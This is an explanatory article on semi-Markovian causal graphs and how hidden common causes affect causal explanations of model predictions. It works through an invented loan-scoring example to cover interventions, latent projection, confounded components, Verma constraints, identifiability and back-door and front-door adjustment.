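# Semi-Markovian causal graphs: how hidden common causes complicate causal explanations of model predictions

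## What does it mean to explain a prediction causally?

A causal graph is a diagram whose points represent variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. Most real systems also contain causes that nobody has measured, and some of these affect two or more of the measured variables. A causal graph that allows for these hidden common causes is called *semi-Markovian*, and it marks each one with a double-headed arrow between two variables. Hidden common causes can make it impossible to compute the effect of a change from records of the system, however many records there are.

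When a model scores a loan application or reads a chest X-ray, the people affected want to know which features of their case were responsible for the prediction, which is a causal question. Popular measures of "feature importance" capture some kind of association between a feature and the prediction. As Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020), these measures do not generally separate features that affect the prediction from features that are merely associated with it. Practitioners seem to want more than association. Sani and colleagues quote a chief scientist who, in an industry survey, called finding causal factors "the holy grail of explainability".

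### A loan model with two features

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. A lender knows two things about each applicant, income $I$ and savings $S$, and each is either low (0) or high (1). The lender's model computes a score,

$$f(I,S) = 0.1 + 0.2\,I + 0.6\,S,$$

and the lender approves a loan at 0.7 or more. There are four kinds of applicant.

| Income $I$ | Savings $S$ | Share of applicants | Score | Decision |
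|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | refuse |

Applicant A has high income and high savings and scores 0.9. Applicant B has neither and scores 0.1. Income affects savings, since people who earn more can save more. Family wealth may affect both, and the lender has no record of it.

It is not obvious how to explain the decisions to A and B, even though we know exactly how the model works. It approves applicants with high savings and rejects the rest, whatever their income. But 80% of high-income applicants get a loan, compared with 20% of low-income applicants. Whether income is a reason for A's approval depends on why income and savings are correlated.

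### Equations, graphs and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and unmeasured noise. The formal definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use has four parts:

- a set $U$ of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
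- a set $V$ of variables whose values the model determines;
- a function for each variable in $V$, written $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the values of its direct causes within $V$ (its "parents") and $u_i$ for its background variables;
- a probability distribution $P(U)$ over the background variables.

All the randomness enters through $U$. Drawing values for the background variables and running the equations in order from causes to effects produces one individual. Repeating this many times produces a population with the distribution $P(V)$ that an observer would find. The equations use a left-pointing arrow because each one assigns a value to an effect based on its causes. In algebra, we can solve $y = 2x$ for $x$, but doing so here would turn the effect $y$ into a cause of $x$.

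The equations determine the graph, which has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ whenever $X$ appears in the function for $Y$. The graph holds less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which, but not how. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

For the loan example, with $W$ for family wealth, the equations have this form:

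$$W \leftarrow U_W, \quad I \leftarrow f_I(W, U_I), \quad S \leftarrow f_S(I, W, U_S), \quad \hat{Y} \leftarrow 0.1 + 0.2\,I + 0.6\,S.$$

The last one is the lender's model. $\hat{Y}$ ("Y-hat") is the prediction, and $Y$ is the outcome being predicted, here whether the applicant repays. Sani and colleagues likewise treat an image classifier's output as a variable $\hat{Y} = f(X)$ at the end of the causal graph, downstream of the pixels and whatever produced them. The prediction is unusual because its equation has no noise term and the lender knows it exactly, whereas nobody has written down the functions that determine people's income and savings.

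An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, sets $X$ to $x$ from outside and so cuts $X$ off from its usual causes. In the equations, $X \leftarrow x$ replaces the function for $X$ and the other equations stay the same. In the graph, the arrows into $X$ disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If something outside the system forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because changing the flame affects only what the flame causes. A randomised trial is an attempt to intervene on people in the same way. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education, insurance and other usual causes no longer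 do.

This relies on two assumptions. The first is that the other equations stay the same when somebody intervenes on $X$, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy or modularity. The second is that "setting $X$ to $x$" means something definite. Their standard example of this failing is the effect of obesity on heart disease, since different ways of changing a person's weight need not have the same consequences. Income has a milder form of the same problem, because a pay rise and a second job both make income high but may affect savings differently. The loan example assumes that any such differences are negligible.

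### Seeing and doing

The conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $Y = y$ among individuals who have $X = x$. The interventional probability $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $Y = y$ if somebody set $X$ to $x$ for everyone. The two can differ when $X$ and $Y$ have a common cause. This is called *confounding*, and the common cause is a confounder. In Wang and colleagues' example, people with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol in a job-training programme and would also do better in the job market without it. The employment rate among those who enrolled therefore mixes the effect of the programme with the effects of education and motivation.

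The loan example shows the mechanism in numbers. Suppose that half of all applicants come from wealthy families, and that income matches family wealth in 80% of cases, so that four in five people from wealthy families have high income and four in five of the others have low income. Suppose also that the chance of high savings is 0.9 for someone with high income and a wealthy family, 0.6 with family wealth alone, 0.4 with high income alone, and 0.1 with neither. These figures reproduce the lender's table exactly. (They are not the only ones that would.)

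Among applicants who have high income, 80% come from wealthy families, so

$$P(S{=}1 \mid I{=}1) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80.$$

If somebody gave everyone a high income, family wealth would stay as it was, with half the population on each side:

$$P(S{=}1 \mid do(I{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65.$$

In general form, the two quantities are

$$P(s \mid i) = \sum_w P(s \mid i, w)\,P(w \mid i), \qquad P(s \mid do(i)) = \sum_w P(s \mid i, w)\,P(w).$$

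The two sums differ only in their weights, because a high income is evidence of a wealthy family when we observe it but not when we cause it. If wealth had no influence on income, $P(w \mid i)$ would equal $P(w)$ and the sums would be equal.

For low income, the same arithmetic gives 0.20 when we observe it and 0.35 when we impose it. Because approval follows savings, these are also the approval rates. High-income applicants are 60 percentage points more likely to get a loan, but raising everyone's income from low to high would increase the approval rate by 30 points. The average score is 0.78 among high-income applicants and 0.22 among low-income ones, a gap of 0.56. When we impose high or low income on everyone, the averages are 0.69 and 0.31. The difference of 0.38 is the *average causal effect* of income on the score, $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(I{=}1)] - E[\hat{Y} \mid do(I{=}0)]$.

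Confounding inflates a real effect here, but it can also produce an association where there is no effect. In an example from the encyclopedia's article on causal models, a woman named Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she does not, but it is 0.26 whether she makes herself eat one or makes herself abstain. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of the limiting case, in which $X$ and $Y$ are both exact copies of a hidden coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Observing $X = 1$ makes $Y = 1$ certain, while setting $X = 1$ leaves the probability of $Y = 1$ at $p$.

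A third kind of question is about what would have happened to one individual, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues borrow an illustration in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, you call heads, and you lose. Calling heads wins no more on average than calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that the coin came up tails, calling tails would have won you $10,000. This is a *counterfactual* effect, and establishing it usually takes stronger assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues arrange the three kinds of question in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining, in which a lender's records are data about seeing. They prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the level above.

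### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

None of this yet shows that an explanation has to be causal. For much of the twentieth century, the leading account was Carl Hempel's, which held that explaining something means deducing it from a law and the facts of the case. By that standard, the loan model's formula and the inputs $I = S = 1$ explain the prediction of 0.9, because the prediction follows from them.

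The philosopher James Woodward reviews the well-known counterexamples in *Explanation*. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and doing so explains the shadow's length. We can just as easily deduce the pole's height from its shadow, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a true generalisation predicts that a man who takes birth control pills won't get pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't. Using statistics instead of laws doesn't solve the problem. Falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, but the correlations among the three are equally consistent with the barometer reading changing the pressure and the pressure causing the storm.

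For Woodward, good explanations differ from bad ones in conveying what the outcome depends on. Lengthening a pole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving the lamp leaves the pole unchanged. On this view, an explanation answers a what-if question about how the outcome would have differed under an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the intervention must be unconfounded and must change the outcome, if at all, only through the supposed cause. The article adds that explanations come in degrees. Hooke's law gives correct answers about a spring only until the spring breaks, and a generalisation that holds under a wider range of interventions answers more what-if questions and to that extent explains more.

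Sani and colleagues apply this idea to prediction algorithms. For them, $X$ helps explain $\hat{Y}$ if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on $X$ changes the distribution of $\hat{Y}$. If A's savings had been low and income the same, the score would have been 0.3 and the lender would have refused. If A's income had been low, the score would have depended on what happened to savings. It would have been 0.7, still enough for approval, with high savings, and 0.1 with low savings. We can't work out which score is right from the lender's formula alone, because we also need the equation for savings.

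Some philosophers object that the interventionist view doesn't explain what makes a claim about a hypothetical intervention true. Interventionists mostly reply that an ordinary scientific theory of the system is enough to ground such claims. The objection matters little for a prediction model's own equation, since anyone with access can change an input and run the program to see the result. The equation that links income to savings can't be checked this way, so there the objection is at least a fair reminder of how much the answer depends on assumptions.

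### Dividing a prediction among its features

A what-if answer covers one change at a time. People often want a more compact explanation, with a single number for each feature that gives its share of the credit or blame. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For predictions, the features are the players.

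The ingredient that makes this possible is a *value function* $v$. For any set $T$ of features, $v(T)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $T$ are fixed at the applicant's values. At one extreme, with nothing fixed, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over everybody. At the other, with everything fixed, $v$ is the applicant's own score. The Shapley value of feature $j$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ features, is

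$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $j$ joins the features already in $T$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $T$ come before $j$. Equivalently, and more simply, we can fix the features one after another in some order, record how much the expected prediction changes when $j$ is fixed, and average that change over all orders. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives both forms. In every order, the changes from all the features add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the Shapley values do too. The number of sets $T$ doubles with each extra feature, so exact computation soon takes a lot of computing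 time.

With two features there are only two orders. For A, $v(\varnothing) = 0.5$, the average score of all applicants, and $v(\{I,S\}) = 0.9$, which leaves 0.4 to divide:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{I\}) - 0.5\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.9 - v(\{S\})\bigr],$$

$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{S\}) - 0.5\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.9 - v(\{I\})\bigr].$$

If, for example, $v(\{I\}) = 0.7$ and $v(\{S\}) = 0.8$, then income gets 0.15 and savings 0.25, which add up to 0.4 as they should. For B, the total to divide between the two features is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$.

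The causal question arises when we fill in the placeholders. Subtracting one formula from the other gives $\phi_I - \phi_S = v(\{I\}) - v(\{S\})$, so which feature deserves more credit for A's score depends on two numbers that the lender's formula does not supply. To compute $v(\{I\})$, we must decide how savings behave when only income is fixed at high, and explanation methods differ on this.

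## What is a semi-Markovian graph?

If someone sets income to a fixed value, the effect on savings depends partly on family wealth, which the lender has not recorded. The two main kinds of causal graph differ in whether they allow for unrecorded causes like this one.

### Markovian and semi-Markovian models

Suppose first that the lender does have family wealth $W$ on file. The graph then has the arrows $W \to I$, $W \to S$ and $I \to S$, and no two of its variables share a hidden cause. Such a model is *Markovian*. Its distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

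$$P(v) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i), \qquad \text{here} \quad P(w,i,s) = P(w)\,P(i \mid w)\,P(s \mid i,w).$$

Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, treat each factor as a separate process that generates one variable from its parents. To intervene on income, we delete $P(i \mid w)$ and keep the other factors. Summing over $w$ then gives the same 0.65 chance of high savings as before. The lender could estimate every factor from the records. This is true of any Markovian model, so observational data are enough to compute the effect of any intervention in such a model.

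When wealth is not on file, the lender sees only the sum

$$P(i,s) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(i \mid w)\,P(s \mid i,w)$$

and can't pull the factors apart. Drawing a graph with just $I \to S$ would be a mistake. Deleting $P(i)$ from $P(i)\,P(s \mid i)$ leaves $P(s \mid i)$, and with it the wrong answer of 0.80. The graph needs a double-headed arrow, $I \leftrightarrow S$, for the missing cause. The arrow does not mean that income and savings cause each other, only that some unmeasured variable may affect both. With it, the graph is semi-Markovian.

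The term has two uses. The broader one comes from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* defines an acyclic model as Markovian if its noise terms are independent of one another and semi-Markovian if they may be correlated. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) accordingly draws a double-headed arrow between two variables when their noise terms are dependent. To put the loan example in this form, we treat wealth as part of the noise. The noise term for income becomes the pair $(W, U_I)$ and the one for savings becomes $(W, U_S)$. These are dependent because both contain $W$.

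The narrower usage keeps the hidden variables as points in the graph and restricts them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, which they first presented in 2002, require each hidden variable to be a root, meaning that it has no causes of its own in the graph, with exactly two measured children. The loan example meets both definitions. If wealth also affected whether people repay, and the graph included repayment, wealth would have three measured children and the model would be semi-Markovian only in Pearl's sense. (Tian and Pearl's other paper has a looser condition, that no hidden variable descends from a measured one.)

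Pairing equations with graphs long predates either definition. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces it to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Statisticians usually call graphs with both kinds of arrow *acyclic directed mixed graphs*. *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) distinguishes two common readings of the double-headed arrow, as a correlation between noise terms and as shorthand for a larger graph with hidden variables. The second reading requires a rule for converting the larger graph into the smaller one.

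### Latent projection

That rule is *latent projection*, which Thomas Verma and Pearl described in 1990. It removes the hidden variables from a graph and records their effects as arrows among the measured ones. In the version that Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, give, the arrows between two measured variables $X$ and $Y$ follow from two conditions:

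- Draw $X \to Y$ if a chain of arrows leads from $X$ to $Y$ and every variable in between is hidden.
- Draw $X \leftrightarrow Y$ if some path between them has an arrowhead pointing at $X$ and another pointing at $Y$, every variable in between is hidden, and no two arrowheads meet at any of those variables.

A more detailed version of the loan example illustrates the rules. Let $M$ be the money an applicant has left each month after paying the bills. Income $I$ affects $M$, and so does family wealth $W$, because wealthy parents sometimes help with the rent. Savings $S$ depend on $M$. The lender records neither $W$ nor $M$. The full graph has five variables and six arrows: $W \to I$, $W \to M$, $I \to M$, $M \to S$, $I \to \hat{Y}$ and $S \to \hat{Y}$. There are three pairs of measured variables to check.

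The chain from income to savings, $I \to M \to S$, passes only through the hidden variable $M$, so we draw $I \to S$. The path $I \leftarrow W \to M \to S$ also passes only through hidden variables. It has arrowheads at $I$ and $S$, and no two arrowheads meet at any variable in between, so we also draw $I \leftrightarrow S$.

We keep the existing arrow $I \to \hat{Y}$ from income to the prediction. The path $I \leftarrow W \to M \to S \to \hat{Y}$ has arrowheads at both ends, but it goes through $S$, which the lender measures, so we don't add a double-headed arrow between $I$ and $\hat{Y}$.

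The existing arrow between savings $S$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ also stays. Every path from $S$ back through $M$ to $\hat{Y}$ goes through income, which the lender measures, so this pair doesn't get a double-headed arrow either.

The resulting graph has four arrows: $I \to S$, $I \leftrightarrow S$, $I \to \hat{Y}$ and $S \to \hat{Y}$. We would have got the same graph by leaving out $M$ and projecting away only $W$. Much of the notation's appeal is that the person drawing the graph need not know how many hidden variables there are or how they connect. Richardson and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden-variable graphs can imply the same independences among the measured variables, but there are only finitely many mixed graphs to consider.

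The condition about meeting arrowheads excludes paths such as $X \leftarrow H_1 \to H_2 \leftarrow H_3 \to Y$. Here $X$ and $Y$ have separate hidden causes that share an effect, and this doesn't make $X$ and $Y$ correlated.

Evans (2014) proves in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* that we can remove the hidden variables in any order and get the same graph. If we remove $W$ first, we get $I \leftrightarrow M$, and removing $M$ then turns $I \leftrightarrow M \to S$ into $I \leftrightarrow S$. The projected graph also implies the same independences among the measured variables as the original, according to Richardson and colleagues. Evans also shows that intervening before projecting gives the same graph as intervening afterward. Intervening on income in the projected loan graph removes $I \leftrightarrow S$ but leaves $I \to S$.

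The procedure can also remove measured variables from a graph. Jung and colleagues suggest using it this way when someone wants to divide an outcome among only a few features. A common cause that is removed then appears as a double-headed arrow.

### Leaving an arrow out is the strong claim

For Tian and Pearl, the double-headed arrow in $I \leftrightarrow S$ means that unmeasured factors *may* influence both income and savings, and it is up to the researcher to rule them out using knowledge of the subject. If family wealth turned out to have no influence on savings, the graph with $I \leftrightarrow S$ would still be correct, only less informative than it could have been. Omitting the arrow is the stronger claim, because it means that no factor the lender left unrecorded, such as wealth, health or region, affects both income and savings.

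Ordinary arrows work the same way. Evans proves that deleting arrows of either kind from a graph never enlarges the set of distributions the graph allows. A graph with every possible arrow rules out no distributions, and each deletion adds an assumption.

Data alone cannot justify the omission. Pearl argues that statistical methods by themselves can neither detect confounding nor correct for it, because confounding is a fact about causes and the observed distribution is compatible with many causal explanations. The lender's table of four shares fits $I \to S$ alone, $I \leftrightarrow S$ alone, or both together, and data on more applicants would not show which is right. Pearl notes that in Bayesian statistics, the influence of prior beliefs about a statistical parameter tends to fade as the sample grows, but that of prior causal assumptions remains substantial at any sample size.

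Whether it is plausible to omit a double-headed arrow therefore depends on the variables. Omitting one between $S$ and $\hat{Y}$ is justified because the lender's formula uses only income and savings. If the graph contained actual repayment $Y$ instead of $\hat{Y}$, the same omission would be hard to defend, since wealthy families can help a relative who falls behind on payments.

### Confounded components

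Double-headed arrows divide the measured variables into groups called *confounded components*, or c-components. (Richardson and colleagues call them *districts*.) Two variables are in the same component if they are connected by a path made up only of double-headed arrows. A variable with no double-headed arrows forms a component by itself. Two variables can belong to the same component without sharing a hidden cause. In an example from Tian and Pearl, the ordinary arrows form a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4 \to Y$, and double-headed arrows connect $X_1$ with $X_3$, $X_2$ with $X_4$, and $X_3$ with $Y$. The components are $\{X_2, X_4\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3, Y\}$. $X_1$ and $Y$ are in the same component because each shares a hidden cause with $X_3$.

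In a Markovian model the distribution has one factor per variable. In a semi-Markovian model it has one factor per component. Put the variables in an order $V_1, \dots, V_n$ in which causes come before their effects, and call the components $S_1, \dots, S_k$. Tian and Pearl prove that

$$P(v) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} Q_j, \qquad Q_j = \prod_{V_i \in S_j} P(v_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}).$$

Algebraically, this is the chain rule of probability with its terms sorted into groups. Each group $Q_j$ equals the distribution that the variables in $S_j$ would have if somebody set all the other variables from outside. We can therefore compute the results of some interventions from observational data, despite the hidden causes.

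A small graph that Tian and Pearl use shows how this works. It has the chain $A \to B \to C \to D$ and one double-headed arrow, $B \leftrightarrow D$, for a hidden cause $U$. The components are $\{A\}$, $\{C\}$ and $\{B, D\}$. The first two factors are $P(a)$ and $P(c \mid a,b)$, which here simplifies to $P(c \mid b)$. The third is

$$Q_{BD} = P(b \mid a)\,P(d \mid a,b,c) = \sum_u P(u)\,P(b \mid a,u)\,P(d \mid c,u).$$

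The expression on the right contains $U$, which nobody has measured. The one in the middle contains only measured variables, so data determine it.

For example, suppose $U$ is a fair coin. When $A = 0$, the chance that $B = 1$ is 0.5 regardless of $U$. When $A = 1$, the chance that $B = 1$ is 0.8 if $U = 1$ and 0.2 if $U = 0$. When $C = 1$, the chance that $D = 1$ is 0.9 if $U = 1$ and 0.3 if $U = 0$. An observer who never sees $U$ would find the following when $C = 1$.

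| $A$ | $B$ | $P(b \mid a)$ | $P(D{=}1 \mid a,b,C{=}1)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

The last row agrees with the formula that uses $U$, which gives $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.39$.

In the loan graph the components are $\{I, S\}$ and $\{\hat{Y}\}$. The factor for the first is $P(i)\,P(s \mid i)$, which is the lender's table of shares. The factorisation gives us nothing new here because income is in the same component as savings, which it affects. For the same reason, we can't compute income's effect on savings from the records.

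### Constraints that are not independences

The products in the table have a curious property. They add up to 0.60 for $A = 0$ and to 0.60 for $A = 1$. This is no accident of the numbers. If we sum $Q_{BD}$ over $b$, the term $P(b \mid a,u)$ adds up to 1 and disappears, and with it goes the only mention of $a$:

$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\,P(d \mid a,b,c) = \sum_u P(u)\,P(d \mid c,u).$$

The left-hand side therefore cannot depend on $a$, however many values the variables have and whatever their distribution. This is a *Verma constraint*. James Robins found it in 1986, and Verma and Pearl brought it to computer science in 1990. It is not a conditional independence between $D$ and $A$. Among cases with $B = C = 1$, for instance, the chance that $D = 1$ is 0.60 when $A = 0$ and 0.78 when $A = 1$.

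Constraints like this make some missing arrows testable. If we add an arrow $A \to D$ to the graph, the sum may vary with $a$, but the graph implies the same independence as before, that $A$ is independent of $C$ given $B$. Tian and Pearl point out that a program that learns graphs only by testing for independences could not tell the two graphs apart. Checking the Verma constraint could distinguish them. Richardson and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which we add $A \to C$ to the original graph instead. No independences then remain among the four measured variables, but the Verma constraint still holds.

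Tian and Pearl gave a systematic procedure for finding these constraints, but could not say whether it found all of them. Evans proved in *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (2015) that, for variables with finitely many values, it finds every constraint that is an equation. The lender's data can't count against the graph, however, because with $I \to S$ in the graph, any table of shares for income and savings is possible.

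### One cause of three variables

The notation loses some information because a double-headed arrow joins only two variables, while a hidden variable can affect three or more. If one hidden cause affects $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, latent projection draws a double-headed arrow between each pair. It draws the same three arrows if each pair has its own hidden cause.

Evans gives an example in which the difference shows up in the data. Suppose $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ do not affect one another and are always equal, taking the value 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A single hidden coin flip that all three copy would produce this, but three independent causes, each shared by one pair, could not. Let $H_{12}$ be the cause that $X_1$ shares with $X_2$, and $H_{13}$ the cause that it shares with $X_3$. Once we know $H_{12}$, nothing else connects $X_1$ to $X_2$, so they can always agree only if $H_{12}$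 fixes the value of both. By the same argument, $H_{13}$ fixes the value of $X_1$. But $H_{12}$ and $H_{13}$ are independent, so each could fix $X_1$ by itself only if $X_1$ were constant, which it is not.

Pearl and Verma claimed that we can always assume hidden variables have exactly two children. Evans notes that this is correct for independences but too restrictive in general. He also proves that no graph whose edges join only pairs of variables can represent every case, however many types of edge it has. He instead uses a graph with *hyper-edges*, each of which can join any number of variables. Experiments can't always distinguish between these graphs. Evans gives two different hyper-edge graphs over three variables that allow the same distributions before and after any intervention on the variables.

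Most work on causal effects still uses pairwise arrows. The information they lose concerns inequalities, such as limits on how often three variables can agree, and the equations that the previous examples relied on still hold.

### Ancestral graphs

*Ancestral graphs* are easily confused with semi-Markovian graphs because they also contain single- and double-headed arrows. The standard source is *Ancestral Graph Markov Models* by Richardson and Spirtes (2002). In an ancestral graph, as *Latent-free equivalent mDAGs* (2022) defines it, no variable may be an ancestor of another to which a double-headed arrow joins it. Each pair of variables therefore has at most one arrow. The loan graph breaks this rule because it has both $I \to S$ and $I \leftrightarrow S$. Its ancestral version keeps only $I \to S$, which there means that income is a direct or indirect cause of savings and leaves open whether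 they also share a hidden cause. Ancestral graphs, and the partial ancestral graphs built from them, are suitable for learning structure from data because they preserve the independences among the measured variables. But how to compute the effect of income on savings depends on whether $I \leftrightarrow S$ is present, and the ancestral version omits that arrow.

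## Why can hidden common causes make an intervention's effect impossible to compute from data?

In a Markovian model, deleting factors from the joint distribution gives the effect of any intervention, as it did for income when the lender had family wealth on file. To set the variables in $T$ to the values $t$, we delete the factors for those variables:

$$P(v \mid do(t)) = \prod_{V_i \notin T} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

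for every $v$ that agrees with $t$, and 0 for every $v$ that does not. This formula is the *truncated factorisation*. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, calls it the g-formula and credits it to Robins.

With hidden variables $U$, an intervention still deletes a factor, but the factor now sits inside a sum:

$$P(v) = \sum_u P(u) \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i, u_i), \qquad P(v \mid do(t)) = \sum_u P(u) \prod_{V_i \notin T} P(v_i \mid pa_i, u_i).$$

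The records give only the total on the left, and the graph determines whether the total on the right can be computed from it. An effect is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every causal model with the given graph and observed distribution. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) requires this only for positive distributions, in which every combination of values has nonzero probability. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models with the same graph and observed distribution that give different values for the effect.

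### Two models of the lender's records

The loan example has two such models. In the *earnings model*, a fair coin decides each person's income, and savings match income with probability 0.8. No hidden variable affects both income and savings. In the *wealth model*, a fair coin decides family wealth, and income always equals wealth. Savings match wealth with probability 0.8, and income has no effect on them.

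| | Earnings model | Wealth model |
|---|---|---|
| Share with $I=1, S=1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share with $I=1, S=0$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share with $I=0, S=1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share with $I=0, S=0$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $P(S{=}1 \mid do(I{=}1))$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average score under $do(I{=}1)$ | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Both models fit the graph with $I \to S$ and $I \leftrightarrow S$, because an arrow permits an influence without requiring one, and both reproduce the lender's table exactly. The effects of income on savings and on the score are therefore not identifiable, even though the lender wrote the scoring formula. If an attribution method requires the average score under $do(I{=}1)$, that average cannot be computed from these records.

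Data on more applicants would not help determine the effect, because the two models produce exactly the same four shares. The records do rule out some values of the effect, and the limits on the remaining values are called bounds.

A graph with $X \to Y$ and $X \leftrightarrow Y$ is called a *bow graph* because the double-headed arrow is drawn curving over the ordinary one. Pearl explains that we can't compute the effect of $X$ on $Y$ from data in this graph because we can always attribute any part of their observed dependence to the hidden cause. Embedding the bow in a larger graph does not remove the problem.

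### Adjusting for measured variables

We can compute effects in many other graphs with hidden causes. The most familiar method is to adjust for measured variables chosen using the *back-door criterion*.

The criterion uses the idea of blocking a path, where a path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set $Z$ blocks a path if the path passes through a member of $Z$ at which two arrowheads do not meet, or if two arrowheads meet at a variable on the path and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in $Z$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given $Z$.

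A set $Z$ satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if it contains no descendants of $X$ and blocks every path between them that has an arrowhead at $X$. The effect is then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The lender can use this to find the effect of savings on the score. Income blocks both back-door paths, $S \leftarrow I \to \hat{Y}$ and $S \leftrightarrow I \to \hat{Y}$. Half of all applicants have high income, so setting everyone's savings to high gives an average score of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.8$, and setting them to low gives $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, an effect of 0.60. The raw gap between applicants with high and low savings is larger, at $0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$, because people with high savings also tend to have high incomes. So the same hidden cause prevents the lender from computing the effect of income on the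 score, but not the effect of savings.

A lender doesn't always need to measure the common cause itself. If family wealth affected income only by paying for education, the back-door path from income to savings would be $I \leftarrow \text{education} \leftarrow W \to S$, and a lender that recorded education could adjust for education instead.

### Measuring what lies in between

If nothing blocks the back-door paths, we may still be able to measure how the cause produces its effect. Suppose income affects savings only through an employer savings scheme. Better-paid workers are more likely to join, and members save more. Let $E$ be 1 for members. Suppose too that family wealth affects who joins only through income. The ordinary arrows are then $I \to E \to S$, and the hidden cause still gives $I \leftrightarrow S$.

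The lender records membership but not wealth. It finds that 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income ones belong to the scheme, and that savings vary as follows.

| Income $I$ | Member $E$ | Share with high savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

These figures agree with the lender's original table. (Among high-income applicants, for example, $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$.) The lender can now compute the effect of income in three steps:

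1. Find the effect of income on membership. The two have no common cause, so giving everyone a high income would make 80% of them members.
2. Find the effect of membership on savings. The only back-door path is $E \leftarrow I \leftrightarrow S$, and income blocks it. Adjusting for income, the chance of high savings is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$ if we enrol everyone and $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$ if we enrol no one.
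3. Combine the two. With high incomes for all, the chance of high savings is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$.

A lender that knew everyone's family wealth could have got the same 0.65 by adjusting for it. In general form, this is the *front-door formula*:

$$P(s \mid do(i)) = \sum_e P(e \mid i) \sum_{i'} P(s \mid i', e)\,P(i').$$

Here $i'$ runs over all income levels, whatever level $i$ we impose. Pearl proves that the formula is correct under three conditions. The intermediate variable must intercept every directed path from the cause to the effect, there must be no unblocked back-door path from the cause to the intermediate variable, and the cause must block every back-door path from the intermediate variable to the effect.

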